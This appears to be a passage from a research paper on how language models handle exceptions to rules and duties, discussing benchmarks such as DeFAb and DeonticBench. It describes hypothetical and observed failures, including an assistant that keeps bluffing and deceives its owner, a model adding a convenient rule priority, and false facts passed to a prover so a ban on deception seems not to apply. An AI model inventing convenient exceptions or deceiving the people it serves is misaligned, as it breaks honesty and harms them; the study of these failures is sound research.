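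*LOGicalThought* (2025) uses a test design that could distinguish inventing exceptions from losing them. A language model adds an "unless" clause to a statement. In one version the evidence shows that the exception is false, so the statement stands, and in the other it shows that the exception is true. A tested model that invents exceptions should fail on the first version, and one that loses them should fail on the second. However, the benchmark labels the second version a contradiction, which treats every exception as rebutting rather than undercutting.

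Models can also make an exception too broad or too narrow when they revise a rule. *DeFAb* (2026) asks them to repair a theory after an observation challenges one of its predictions. In its introductory example, a theory predicts that birds fly, and the useful repair makes an exception for penguins. A repair passes if it withdraws the challenged prediction and keeps the others. But an exception for a single penguin can also pass, just as an exception for people called John Doe can pass Kant's test.

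For a strict duty, inventing an exception is usually worse than losing one, if the duty has any to lose. For example, a household assistant with a duty not to deceive may still bluff in a fair card game. If it loses that exception, it just doesn't bluff when it could, but if it invents another, it deceives somebody. With defeasible duties, losing an exception can be just as serious, since Ann might leave an injured cyclist in the road to be on time for lunch.

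Sticking to earlier conclusions therefore protects a strict duty only when the earlier conclusion was that the duty applies. Suppose the assistant has concluded that it may bluff, and then learns that its owner will unknowingly pay for an upgrade if she loses. If it responds as GPT-5.1 usually did to defeating facts in DERELAB, it will keep bluffing and break the duty not to deceive, because it fails to apply the exception to its permission.

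Designers can reduce the risk by writing the strict rule themselves and letting the model supply only the facts. An older version of the tax tasks in DeonticBench did this by providing the whole tax statute in Prolog. A model that cannot edit the rules cannot add a convenient priority, as GPT-4o did for the feverish patient, but it can still get the facts wrong, which was the most common error in the tax calculations. If it wrongly reports that a false statement is a move in a fair game, the prover will validly infer from that false input that the ban on deceiving doesn't apply.
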